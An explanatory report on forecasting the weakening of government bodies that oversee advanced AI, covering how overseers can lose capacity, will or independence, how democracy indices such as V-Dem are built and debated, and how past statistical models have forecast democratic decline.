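# Forecasting the erosion of the political institutions meant to oversee advanced AI

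## What does government oversight of advanced AI consist of, and how can it be lost?

Most advanced AI systems are large models trained on vast amounts of text, images and code. They can write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build the most capable ones. Government oversight is the work public bodies do to find out what these systems can do, set rules for them, check that companies obey and penalise those that do not. An *AI overseer* is a public body with a duty to test, investigate or regulate advanced AI systems or their makers. Most of these bodies are only a few years old.

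Political scientists have spent decades measuring how elections, courts and civil services decay. If these measures change before an overseer fails, they could warn of the failure. Whether they do depends first on what an overseer can lose.

### The tasks of oversight

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI oversight to car safety. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, analyses the results, publishes them and sets national standards. The US arrangement for AI is much looser. The leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with a small government testing centre. A full system would cover five tasks, roughly in this order.

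1. **Learning what a model can do.** A testing centre with its own technical specialists puts the model through trials, ideally before release. The trials might check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.
2. **Setting rules.** A legislature passes a law, and a ministry, regulator or standards body fills in the detail.
3. **Inspecting.** A regulator demands documents, questions staff and investigates accidents.
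4. **Punishing.** A regulator or prosecutor fines the company or orders the product off the market, and courts decide whether the penalty stands.
5. **Answering for all of this.** Legislative committees, auditors, judges and journalists ask the overseer what it did and why. They can do this properly only if it publishes its findings.

A single agency rarely does all five tasks, and each task depends on the others. A regulator will struggle to fine a company for hiding a danger that nobody tested for. A testing centre without a regulator to act on its findings can do little about a danger except report it.

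### Capacity, will and independence

In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He proposed judging the executive branch by its capacity, meaning its resources and the professionalism of its officials, and by its autonomy, which the World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes as "protection from political micromanagement".

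Fukuyama deliberately left out the goals. On his definition, governance is about how well officials carry out their political masters' wishes, whatever those are. That works for schools or policing, which nearly every government wants. It works less well for AI, where the masters may not want any oversight at all, so a further element has to come in:

- *Capacity* is the staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers an overseer needs to do its work.
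- *Will* is the readiness of those in power to pass, fund and enforce rules on AI.
- *Independence* is an overseer's protection against dismissal, defunding or silencing because of its findings.

Outside observers can easily confuse a government's capacity with its will. Fukuyama notes that the United States collected far more tax during the two World Wars than it does in peacetime, so the lower peacetime rate reflects a choice about the size of government, not an inability to collect. Similarly, if an AI regulator issues no fines in a year, it may lack investigators, it may have orders to be lenient, or companies may have followed the rules.

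To distinguish the elements of oversight, suppose a country has a testing office with 200 engineers, a legal right to examine any model before release, and a director with a fixed five-year term.

If AI companies offer triple the salary and 150 of the engineers leave, the office loses its capacity to do the work, even though ministers still want the tests and the director's job is still safe.

In another case, the office keeps all its staff, but a new government repeals the rule that allowed it to block a dangerous release. The office still writes accurate and candid reports, but nobody has the will to act on them.

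An oversight office can also lose its independence while its staff, budget and rules all survive and ministers keep promising tough enforcement. Suppose the president dismisses the director over a report that embarrassed a favoured company, and the successor clears every finding with the president's staff. The office still looks busy and well funded, but outsiders can no longer trust what it publishes. This loss is probably the hardest to detect, because neither the budget nor the headcount changes.

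These losses tend to occur together, since a government that has lost interest in an overseer will often cut its funding next. More independence is not always better. Fukuyama noted that advisers urge poor countries to reduce the autonomy of their bureaucracies, while rich countries try to increase it. He attributed the difference to capacity, because autonomy is more useful when officials are competent.

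### Political decay and weak regulation

Four terms from political science recur in any discussion of institutional decline.

*Democratic backsliding* is the weakening of a democracy's elections, freedoms or checks on power, usually by elected leaders. *Autocratization* is broader and covers any substantial move away from democracy, including by states that are already autocratic. *Executive aggrandizement* occurs when elected leaders remove checks on themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a steady centralisation of power that dismantles democracy step by step, and sees clear signs of it in the United States. The definition in Brookings' *Democratic erosion* also includes interference with the independence of the civil service, which directly affects AI oversight bodies because civil servants run them. *State capacity* is the state's institutional capability to carry out policies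 that benefit households and firms, a definition that Savoia and Sen's *Measurement and evolution of state capacity* borrows from the economists Besley and Persson.

Weak regulation is different from all of these, because a healthy democracy may decide to regulate lightly or to close an agency. In 1995, for example, a new majority in the US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own staff of scientific advisers, after 23 years. Congress lost real expertise, but it did so as the result of an ordinary election.

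An autocracy may regulate AI strictly. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the democracy-measuring project V-Dem, places China among the lowest-scoring countries in the world. That score doesn't measure whether Chinese officials can make an AI company comply, and Fukuyama observed that an authoritarian regime can be well governed. The report also newly lists Britain as autocratizing, yet Britain's AI testing body has about eight times the budget of the American one, according to figures in ABC News. Executive aggrandizement might even produce strict AI rules if a leader without checks wanted them, though the same leader could cancel them overnight.

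State capacity is too general a measure of a government's ability to oversee AI. A state can be good at collecting taxes and bad at hiring machine learning engineers. Fukuyama pointed to Brazil, where observers speak of "islands of excellence" within the state that any national average would hide. An AI overseer might likewise be much more competent than the rest of its government, or much less.

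So the link between political decay and weak AI oversight has to be tested. Fukuyama likewise argued that anyone who defines democracy to include good governance, or the reverse, cannot test whether the two go together.

### A question that can be scored

"Will AI oversight erode?" is too vague to be right or wrong about. A better question is: what is the probability that a named overseer loses a named function within a set time, given the indicators available today? In symbols, the forecaster estimates

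P(L = 1 | X),

where L equals 1 if the overseer loses the function between today and the deadline and 0 if it does not, and X stands for everything anyone could measure by today. The phrase "available today" excludes more than it seems to. V-Dem published its scores for 2025 in March 2026, so a forecaster working in December 2025 could not have used them, however well they fit events in hindsight.

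The forecaster also needs events that an outsider can check. Events that happen to the overseer itself are a safer guide than results such as the number of AI accidents. Fukuyama rejected output measures for good reason, since results also depend on other factors. Exam results, for example, depend on pupils' families and friends as well as on schools. Similarly, a year without an AI disaster may have nothing to do with the overseer's work.

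| Event that counts as loss | What it mainly removes | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The government abolishes the overseer, or moves it and drops its functions | Capacity | Laws, executive orders |
| The overseer loses a third or more of its staff or budget within a year | Capacity | Budget documents, staff counts |
| Developers stop giving it access to models before release, or its right to access lapses | Capacity | Agreements, developers' own safety reports |
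| A court strikes down its powers | Capacity | Judgments |
| Lawmakers repeal, suspend or postpone the rules, or federal action displaces state rules (*pre-emption*) with nothing in their place | Will | Laws, official journals |
| It opens no case for a year despite public evidence of breaches | Will | Enforcement records |
| A political leader dismisses its head before the term ends, or leaves the post empty for six months | Independence | Announcements, press reports |
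| It stops publishing findings, or must clear them with politicians first | Independence | Its website, testimony to legislators |

The cut-offs of a third, a year and six months are conventions. Others would work, as long as forecasters fix them before they see the outcome.

Renaming an oversight body is not in itself a loss of oversight. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) counted the American federal agencies that had been terminated. He left out agencies that had only changed their name or moved whole into a larger body, and counted an agency as terminated only if it vanished with all its functions or if its name, location and function had all changed. By that standard, the US testing centre's halt in publishing counts as a loss, but its two renamings do not.

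### Base rates and scores

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable cases, and a forecast should start there. Lewis followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, as Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, though Lewis's article gives 62%. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the yearly rate was 251 ÷ 6,550, or a little under 4%. At that rate, an agency has about an 18% chance of ending within five years.

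The answer depends heavily on the comparison group. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 endings among 421 agencies over about half a century. Lewis objected that Kaufman's sample left out every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973, and so favoured the durable ones. AI overseers are young and many are small, which makes Lewis's group the closer match. The 4% figure covers only agencies ending, the first row of the table. An agency can also lose its staff or its ability to speak out, and there is no reason to expect those losses to be as rare.

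*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of 50 overseers a 20% chance of losing a function, the forecasts are well calibrated if ten of them do and far too low if 25 do. A forecaster who gives every overseer the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones are in danger. Calibration is also slow to check when events are rare. With ten overseers and a 4% yearly rate of abolition, there would be about one abolition every two and a half years.

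The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three overseers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of losing their function, and only the first loses it. The squared gaps are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the Brier score is about 0.047. A forecaster who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

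When events are rare, a useless forecast can have a Brier score that looks excellent. If 4 overseers in 100 fail, a forecaster who gives each one a 0% chance of failing scores 0.04. Giving each one a 4% chance scores 0.038, and a forecast shows skill only if it scores lower than that.

Two other measures show how well a model ranks cases by risk. *AUC-ROC* is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *AUC-PR* summarises the trade-off between the share of real events the model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. It is stricter for rare events, since random guessing scores only about the base rate. Suppose there are 40 losses in 1,000 agency-years, and a model flags 30 of them along with 96 of the 960 safe cases. Catching 75% of losses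 at a 10% false alarm rate raises the model's AUC-ROC, but only 30 of its 126 alarms (24%) are correct, which lowers its AUC-PR.

### Which states produce advanced AI

On current figures, the United States and China are far ahead of other states in AI computing power. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Ownership is more uneven than location, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

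China is closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The American lead is clearer at the very top. On Arena, a website where users vote blind on models' answers, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd overall for the week of 16–22 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Those votes measure what users like more than what models can do. A Chinese state institute that scored 46 countries on AI innovation also put the United States first, with 78 points to China's 60 and the third-place country another 20 points behind China, according to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*.

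The American and Chinese AI industries also pose different problems for an overseer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. A regulator in Washington can learn a great deal by watching three companies, while a regulator in Beijing would have to watch many more to learn as much.

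The United States and China are therefore the major producers, with South Korea a distant third by number of models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain and Germany as marginal in the largest AI computing systems, but Britain and the European Union belong in the comparison because of their oversight. Britain has one of the better-funded testing bodies, and the EU's AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in Europe. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, the Act's first bans took effect in 2025, the same year South Korea passed a national AI law and the United States turned towards deregulation.

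## How is institutional decay measured, and can the scores be trusted?

Most measures of political decay begin with human judgement. Researchers ask experts how free the press is, or how well parliament checks the government, then turn the answers into numbers and combine them into an index. The largest project of this kind is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Nord and colleagues report that more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute to it, about three-quarters of them with doctorates. V-Dem's best-known product is the *Liberal Democracy Index* (LDI), a score from 0 to 1 that combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive.

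### From an expert's answer to a score

V-Dem asks its experts hundreds of narrow questions, each with a fixed set of written answers, rather than asking how democratic a country is. One question is whether a national election was free and fair, taking everything into account. The answers run from 0, for an election so flawed that the official result had little to do with what voters wanted, to 4, for one with only minor and mostly unintentional errors. Five to ten experts usually answer each question for a given country and year. They often disagree, typically by almost a full point on a scale from 0 to 4.

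Some of that disagreement is about facts and some is about strictness, since one expert's 3 may be another's 2. A plain average would mix them up. V-Dem therefore runs the answers through a statistical model, as Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. It belongs to the same family as the models that exam designers use to allow for hard and easy questions. For each question, the model supposes that a country has a true but hidden level, z, in a given year. An expert perceives z with some error and chooses an answer according to personal cut-off points. In symbols, expert r gives answer k when

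τ(r, k) < z + e(r) ≤ τ(r, k + 1),

where e(r) is the expert's error and the τs are that expert's cut-offs. The model estimates the hidden levels, the cut-offs and the usual size of each expert's errors together.

Suppose two experts lower their rating of press freedom from 4 to 3 in the same year, while a third goes from 3 to 2. The model treats the third expert as a stricter rater who saw the same decline. If a fourth expert raises their rating that year, the model attributes larger errors to that expert and gives their ratings less weight. The model produces an estimate for each question, with a range of uncertainty that is wider where experts disagree more.

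V-Dem then uses another model to combine six to nine expert-rated questions into each of three components: clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Two more components, the share of adults who may vote and whether voters choose the country's officials, need much less judgement. The *Electoral Democracy Index* (EDI) averages two combinations of these five components, one that adds them and one that multiplies them. The multiplication stops a country from making up for sham elections with universal suffrage.

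A separate liberal component index (LCI) is the average of three scores: equality before the law and civil liberties, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. V-Dem's codebook combines the two indices as follows:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × LCI + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × LCI

Half of the weight is on the product, so a high score requires both real elections and real limits on power. The exponent is set so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect LCI of 1 gets an LDI of 0.5.

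### The American score for 2025

The LDI of the United States fell from 0.85 in 2015 to 0.73 by 2020, then recovered to 0.79 by 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*. It slipped to 0.75 in 2024 and dropped to 0.57 in 2025, which took the country from 20th to 51st place out of 179. Nord and colleagues found only six larger one-year falls anywhere since 2000. Five followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of extra powers.

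| Part of the score | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and civil liberties | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |
| Clean elections | Rating of the 2024 elections | Same rating reused |
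| *Electoral Democracy Index* | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 |
| *Liberal Democracy Index* | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 |

Anyone can check the total. The average of 0.61, 0.84 and 0.82 is about 0.76, and 0.74 raised to the power 1.585 is about 0.62. The formula then gives 0.155 + 0.19 + 0.236, or about 0.58. The published figure is 0.57, and rounding could explain the difference.

By the same arithmetic, the LDI would have been about 0.67 if the EDI had stayed at 0.84. Weaker checks and civil liberties therefore account for roughly half of the LDI's fall that year, and the drop in the EDI, which came mostly from lower scores for freedom of expression, accounts for the rest. The score for legislative constraints, which reflects how readily Congress questions and investigates the executive, fell 29% in a single year, while the score for the courts held up much better.

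Election scores also held up, partly because V-Dem's experts answer most questions about elections only for years with a national election. The 2025 score therefore reuses their verdict on the 2024 elections, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. This limited how far the LDI could fall, because election questions carry so much weight in the EDI. By the formula, each further drop of 0.05 in the EDI would have lowered the LDI by about 0.04. The same rule means that if pressure on election officials builds up over two years, the index may show all of it in the year of the next vote.

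### When a fall counts as decline, and when the public hears of it

Small movements in a score can be noise, so V-Dem uses a rule called Episodes of Regime Transformation to identify real change. It applies the rule to the EDI but not the LDI. A possible episode of autocratization begins when the EDI falls by more than 0.01 in a year. V-Dem counts it as an episode only if the total decline exceeds 0.1 within several years, and then dates its start to the first year of decline. Countries at least three-quarters of the way to that threshold go on a watchlist.

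The cut-off is a matter of choice. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes* (2021) defends a 10% threshold, arguing that it captures declines that stop short of regime breakdown without stretching the concept too far, and recommends repeating any analysis with other thresholds. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the start and end points of episodes "in many respects arbitrary", and they make the same criticism of the borders between V-Dem's regime categories. A fall from one of these categories to a lower one is called an *adverse regime transition*. The United States underwent one in 2025, from liberal to electoral democracy, but the uncertainty range around its score still overlaps with the higher category.

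The rule reduces false alarms but delays real ones. V-Dem dates the start of American democracy's decline to 2024 but first listed the country as an autocratizer in March 2026. Each year's scores are published the following March, so an attack on the courts in January 2025 could not affect a published score for 14 months. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, with new experts and corrections that go back to the first year covered. A researcher who tests a forecasting method on today's figure for 2015 is therefore using information that nobody had in 2015.

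An annual index is a *lagging indicator* of the events it records, because it moves after they happen. It could still be a *leading indicator* of slower consequences, such as the weakening of a regulator, if it moves before they do. The chief economist of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research business that publishes a rival index, calls that index "a leading indicator of present and future risk" for companies, because governments with few limits on their power can interfere with business as they please, according to Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump’s Inauguration*. That is a reason to expect the index to predict trouble, but it needs to be tested against later outcomes.

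### How other measures score the United States

Several organisations rate American democracy by other methods. Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores political rights and civil liberties. The EIU's index also covers political participation and political culture. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, built a 23-question meter for the United States alone. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys academics in the field several times a year and asks them for a single rating from 0 to 100. Its latest results are in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

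| Measure | Before | After | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI (0 to 1) | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | 18% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 3% |
| EIU (0 to 10) | 7.85 (2024) | 7.65 (2025) | 2% |
| The Century Foundation (0 to 100) | 79 (2024) | 57 (2025) | 22% |
| Bright Line Watch (0 to 100) | 67 (November 2024) | 53 (April 2025) | 14% |

All five measures fell, but the largest fall is about ten times the smallest. Part of the difference comes from what each measure includes. In The Century Foundation's index, the executive, Congress, the courts and high-level corruption together count for 30 of the 100 points. Their score dropped from 22 to 10, which accounts for more than half of the overall decline. Elections count for 15 points, and their score did not change. An index that gives more weight to elections, turnout or political culture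 would have fallen less in the same year.

The Century meter is also weaker evidence than its precision suggests. One author designed the questions and did the scoring, and colleagues then reviewed and confirmed the results. They scored 2024 in late 2025, already knowing what had followed. They say they tried to keep hindsight out, but there was no rating made in 2024 to compare with theirs.

The measures also sometimes disagree about the direction of change. Between 2020 and 2023, V-Dem's score for the United States rose from 0.73 to 0.79, Freedom House's stayed at 83 and the EIU's slipped from 7.92 to 7.85. In 2024, V-Dem's score fell by 0.04 while Freedom House's rose by one point. Polity, an older index that runs from −10 to +10, differs more from the others. It cut the American score from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, below its own threshold for a democracy, while V-Dem still classed the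 country as a liberal democracy. Polity has lacked steady funding and no longer publishes every year, as Pew Research Center notes, so it is of little use for following events since 2020.

Bright Line Watch publishes its scores by far the fastest. Its expert rating of US democracy was 55 in February 2025, a few weeks after the change of president and 13 months before V-Dem published anything about that year. The rating fell to 53 in April and was 54 in September. It rose to 58 around the turn of the year, dipped to 57 in February and March 2026, and reached 60 in July 2026, when 568 political scientists took part. The project's experts had recently given similar ratings to Mexico (60) and Poland (63), and a much higher one to Britain (83).

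Bright Line Watch's ratings also show a smaller drop than V-Dem's scores when 2025 is compared with the low point of Donald Trump's first term. At the end of 2025, the Bright Line Watch rating was three points below its first-term low of 61. V-Dem's 2025 score was 0.16 below its first-term low, equivalent to 16 points on a 100-point scale. Experts who give one overall rating may be averaging things that V-Dem's formula multiplies together, and the two groups of experts answer quite different questions.

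### Have the experts become harsher?

All of these measures depend on judgement, and the people making the judgements can change their standards. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng defend an argument they first made in 2023. V-Dem and many newspapers claim that democracy is declining around the world. Little and Meng reasoned that if this were true, the decline should also appear in facts that need little judgement, above all election results. Leaders who restrict the press or pack the election commission do so to stay in power, so incumbents should be winning more often and by larger margins.

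They found no such trend. The rate at which ruling parties lose elections has been roughly flat since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Leaders reached term limits 234 times between 2000 and 2018 and seriously tried to evade them in 60 of those cases, with no clear rise in attempts over the period. The evidence on the press is mixed, since governments now jail more journalists but killings of journalists have declined since about 2008. An average of a dozen such indicators kept rising slowly after 2000, while expert-based indices began to fall.

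The two political scientists offered two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have moved to subtler methods that don't show up in simple facts, or experts may have become harsher after a decade of alarming news about democracy. They thought harsher coding explains at least part of the gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle cheating should still be winning more often. This inference could be wrong, because unpopular incumbents might be cheating more just to win as often as before. The political scientists acknowledged that possibility but knew of no evidence for it.

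V-Dem's statistical model corrects for an expert who is always strict and gives less weight to one whose ratings drift away from those of colleagues. But if every expert on a country becomes stricter at the same time, the model will probably record a decline that never happened, as Knutsen and colleagues concede. They include V-Dem's founding director, so they have a stake in whether the scores can be trusted, but they ran several tests that could have counted against the scores.

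Between 2012 and 2022, the EDI fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. This suggests that raters' pessimism is not lowering scores everywhere, since most countries should then have declined together. Scores on questions about censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often, while scores on questions about the conduct of elections fell least. Year-to-year changes have also become less alike across countries.

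Knutsen and colleagues also tested whether experts had become harsher by checking how they revised their old answers, which V-Dem allows. Harsher experts should mark down earlier years. Between the 2019 and 2023 versions of the 23 expert-rated questions behind the EDI, fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed any answer, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. However, this test would not detect experts who apply a tougher standard to each new year but never revise their old answers.

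They also criticised the rival indicators. Among countries with an EDI of at least 0.4, the correlation between the EDI and the index of simple facts is just 0.16, so the two measure largely different things. Some of the facts are also ambiguous. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa abolished term limits to stay in office, while Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them as he centralised power. In the index, 43% of country-years are missing at least a quarter of their data.

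In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict existing democracy scores instead of inventing a new index. The model uses 26 observable facts, such as vote shares, seat shares, the right to vote and changes of government. Its training data stopped before 2000, before talk of backsliding took hold, so it learned how experts of that time translated facts into scores. It then applied the same standard to each year up to 2022. If experts have since become harsher, their scores should fall below the predictions.

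| Average across 167 countries, on a 0 to 1 scale | Published score | Predicted from observable facts |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI, 2005 to 2022 | 0.518 to 0.494 | 0.518 to 0.542 |
| Freedom House, 2005 to 2022 | 0.586 to 0.526 | 0.607 to 0.641 |
| Polity, 2005 to 2018 | 0.682 to 0.705 | 0.672 to 0.705 |

Polity's scores matched the predicted scores almost exactly. V-Dem's were 0.048 below by 2022, though most of its yearly scores lay within the margin of error. Freedom House's were 0.115 below, far outside the margin. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that Freedom House's methods changed around 2006, when it reworded questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, and they doubt that its scores reliably track change over time. They found a slight worldwide decline in the predicted scores from about 2018, but thought "stasis" summed up the results better than backsliding.

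Most of the 26 facts the model uses come from elections, so a crackdown on the media affects its predictions only if it helps the ruling party at the next vote. The predictions were clearly more favorable than V-Dem's scores for countries including Hungary, India and Turkey. Either V-Dem's experts were too pessimistic about those countries or they saw problems that election results don't reveal, and the model can't be used to determine which.

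*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) examines whether experts' ratings of democracy are biased. Most of the team belong to Bright Line Watch, and they acknowledge that they may be part of the problem if attention to backsliding causes bias. In October 2022 they asked 682 political scientists about their use of Twitter. Those who posted about American democracy every week rated it at 66, those who mainly read Twitter rated it at 68, and those who stayed off Twitter rated it at 65. Political scientists who answered many of Bright Line Watch's surveys were no more pessimistic than those who answered few.

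In mid-2023, a recurring survey of political scientists included new questions about V-Dem. Of 544 respondents, 60 had been invited to rate countries for V-Dem and 44 had accepted. Those invited rated 12 of 13 countries higher than the other respondents did, and those willing to work for V-Dem rated all 13 higher than those unwilling. So V-Dem does not seem to attract unusually pessimistic political scientists. However, few of these respondents had rated the country they specialise in, and a comparison among political scientists can't detect pessimism shared by the whole profession. The surveys also began only in 2017, after the suspected shift in standards had started.

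Comparing the experts' ratings with the public's provides some outside check. The experts consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher than ordinary Americans did, and the gap did not shrink between 2017 and 2023. But the experts' views on 30 specific democratic standards correlate strongly with those of Democrats (around 0.8) and much less with those of Republicans.

### What this means for the American scores

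The dispute gives little reason to dismiss the drop in the US score in 2025. Little and Meng write about worldwide averages and say explicitly that they are not arguing that individual countries are miscoded. The four V-Dem investigators who find the annual report overstated point out that the world average barely moved in 2025, from 0.374 to 0.372, and that 175 of 179 countries had no significant change in their LDI. But they agree with the report on the United States, and call the drop there the largest in the country's history.

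The size of the 2025 fall in the American EDI is less certain. Every part of the score that fell rests on expert judgement, and a model like the one Weitzel and colleagues built would be little help in checking it, because a year without a national election adds almost no new data. The gap they found does allow a rough comparison. Scores for the average country drifted 0.048 below the model's predictions over two decades, while the American EDI fell by twice that in one year. A gradual tightening of experts' standards would not explain such a sudden fall, though an abrupt tightening among experts on the United States, most of whom presumably dislike this president, might explain part of it.

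Some of the events the experts were reacting to can be counted. Nord and colleagues list 225 executive orders in 2025 against 49 laws passed by Congress, the dismissal of inspectors general at at least 17 agencies, and more than 300,000 departures from the federal workforce. These figures support the direction of the scores, but there is no agreed method for converting them into a score, so they can't be used to determine whether the right number for 2025 is 0.57 or 0.65.

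The experts' rating has since climbed from 53 to 60 under the same president, which is evidence against a bias that only makes them harsher. They may have seen the courts and the opposition hold up better than they feared, or they may have got used to events. The same group has tended to be too pessimistic in its forecasts, which makes an overreaction in early 2025 more plausible. The agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their raters read the same news and many of them share a profession.

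The best available figure for 2026 is Bright Line Watch's rating of 60, which dates from before the midterm elections. V-Dem will publish its score for the year in March 2027 if it keeps to its usual schedule. That score will be the first since Trump returned to office to include a new assessment of American elections, so it could rise or fall considerably even if little else has changed.

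## How well have statistical models forecast democratic decline?

An index score describes a past year. A forecasting model uses what researchers knew about each country at one date to estimate the chance of democratic decline in the following years. The early models focused mostly on wars and coups, and their designers treated the end of a democracy as one of several kinds of instability.

### The Political Instability Task Force

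The CIA funded the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics who tried to predict which countries would become unstable. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, presented a model that forecasts civil wars, mass killings by the state and "adverse regime changes" two years ahead. Most of these regime changes are large moves from democracy towards authoritarian rule, in which a country falls at least six points on the Polity index within three years. V-Dem's adverse regime transitions can be far smaller.

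The model has four inputs:

- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, relative to the world average that year
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminates severely against a minority.

The researchers counted 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a rate of 1.9%. Because the episodes were rare, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine, where doctors compare patients with similar people who stayed healthy. For each of the 117 episodes with usable data, they picked three stable countries from the same region and year and compared all four countries as they had been two years before the instability began. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each input multiplied the odds of instability.

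In some partial democracies, politics had become a contest between uncompromising blocs, which is called factionalism in the Polity data. Their odds of an adverse regime change were 157 times those of a full autocracy with the same values on the other inputs. The odds were clearly much higher, but the exact multiple is unreliable because the estimate rests on only 49 regime changes and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 to 1,164.

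The model correctly classified about 80% of the countries heading for instability and 82% of the stable ones. For adverse regime changes alone, both figures were 87.8%. These rates would produce many false alarms in practice. Of 1,000 country-years, about 19 would come before an episode of instability, and the model would flag 15 of them. It would also flag about 179 of the 981 stable ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. The real share could be higher or lower, because taking the stable cases from the same regions as the unstable ones made the two groups harder to tell apart, while requiring the stable cases to be stable for seven years made them easier to tell apart.

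The model was also better at identifying which countries were at risk than at predicting when they would become unstable. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. The model was therefore less useful for judging the danger in a particular year than its headline accuracy suggests.

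Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, applied the model to other periods and found that it had performed best from 1995 to 2004, the same decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it on new data. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings, which took place in autocracies, did not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Models of armed conflict and non-violent uprisings had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which is a problem for any model trained on several decades of history.

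More sophisticated statistics may not improve forecasts much. The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012) reported on a tournament in which most forecasting techniques gave similar forecasts, given the same theory and data. Rare kinds of instability were still hard to forecast two years ahead.

### V-Dem's model of regime transitions

Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, built a model of democratic decline itself, which V-Dem calls Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions, or PART. The dashboard at V-Dem's *V-Forecast* explains the steps:

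1. V-Dem puts each country in one of four categories every year: closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy or liberal democracy. The event to predict is a drop to a lower category in at least one of the next two years.
2. The researchers gather more than 400 variables on 169 countries. Most are V-Dem's own, and the others cover national income, population, the political power of ethnic groups, coups and armed conflict. The records start in 1970 and contain more than 7,000 country-years.
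3. Three methods each estimate a probability. A penalised logistic regression adds up the inputs with weights, and shrinks those weights so that it does not fit noise. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
4. The forecast is the plain average of the three, p = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3.

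To test the model, the researchers trained it on data up to 2009, forecast 2011–12 from the 2010 figures, then added another year of data and repeated this. The test forecasts for 2010 to 2019 had an AUC-ROC of 0.85, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

The AUC-PR was 0.45, more than ten times the score of about 0.04 expected from guessing. At that level, the model still often ranked countries that kept their category as higher risk than countries that fell.

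V-Dem (2019) reconstructed forecasts for 2017–18 after the fact. Five of the ten countries with the highest estimated risk fell, while ten countries picked at random would have included about one that did. But 14 countries fell in total, so the top ten left out nine of them, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 36%.

V-Dem's base rate of about 4% over two years implies roughly seven falls among 169 countries, but there were twice as many in 2017–18. Based on the model's probabilities, the most likely number of falls in the top ten was three, with a 14% chance of five or more. One period isn't enough to show that the probabilities were too low, but the result fits the warning from Bowlsby and colleagues about learning from the past.

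The tests probably overstate the model's accuracy, for two reasons. The dashboard uses a later, revised edition of V-Dem's data for all its test forecasts, including those for 2011–12, so the model had better figures for 2010 than anyone had at the time. V-Dem also publishes its data in March, when a two-year forecast has only about 21 months left to run.

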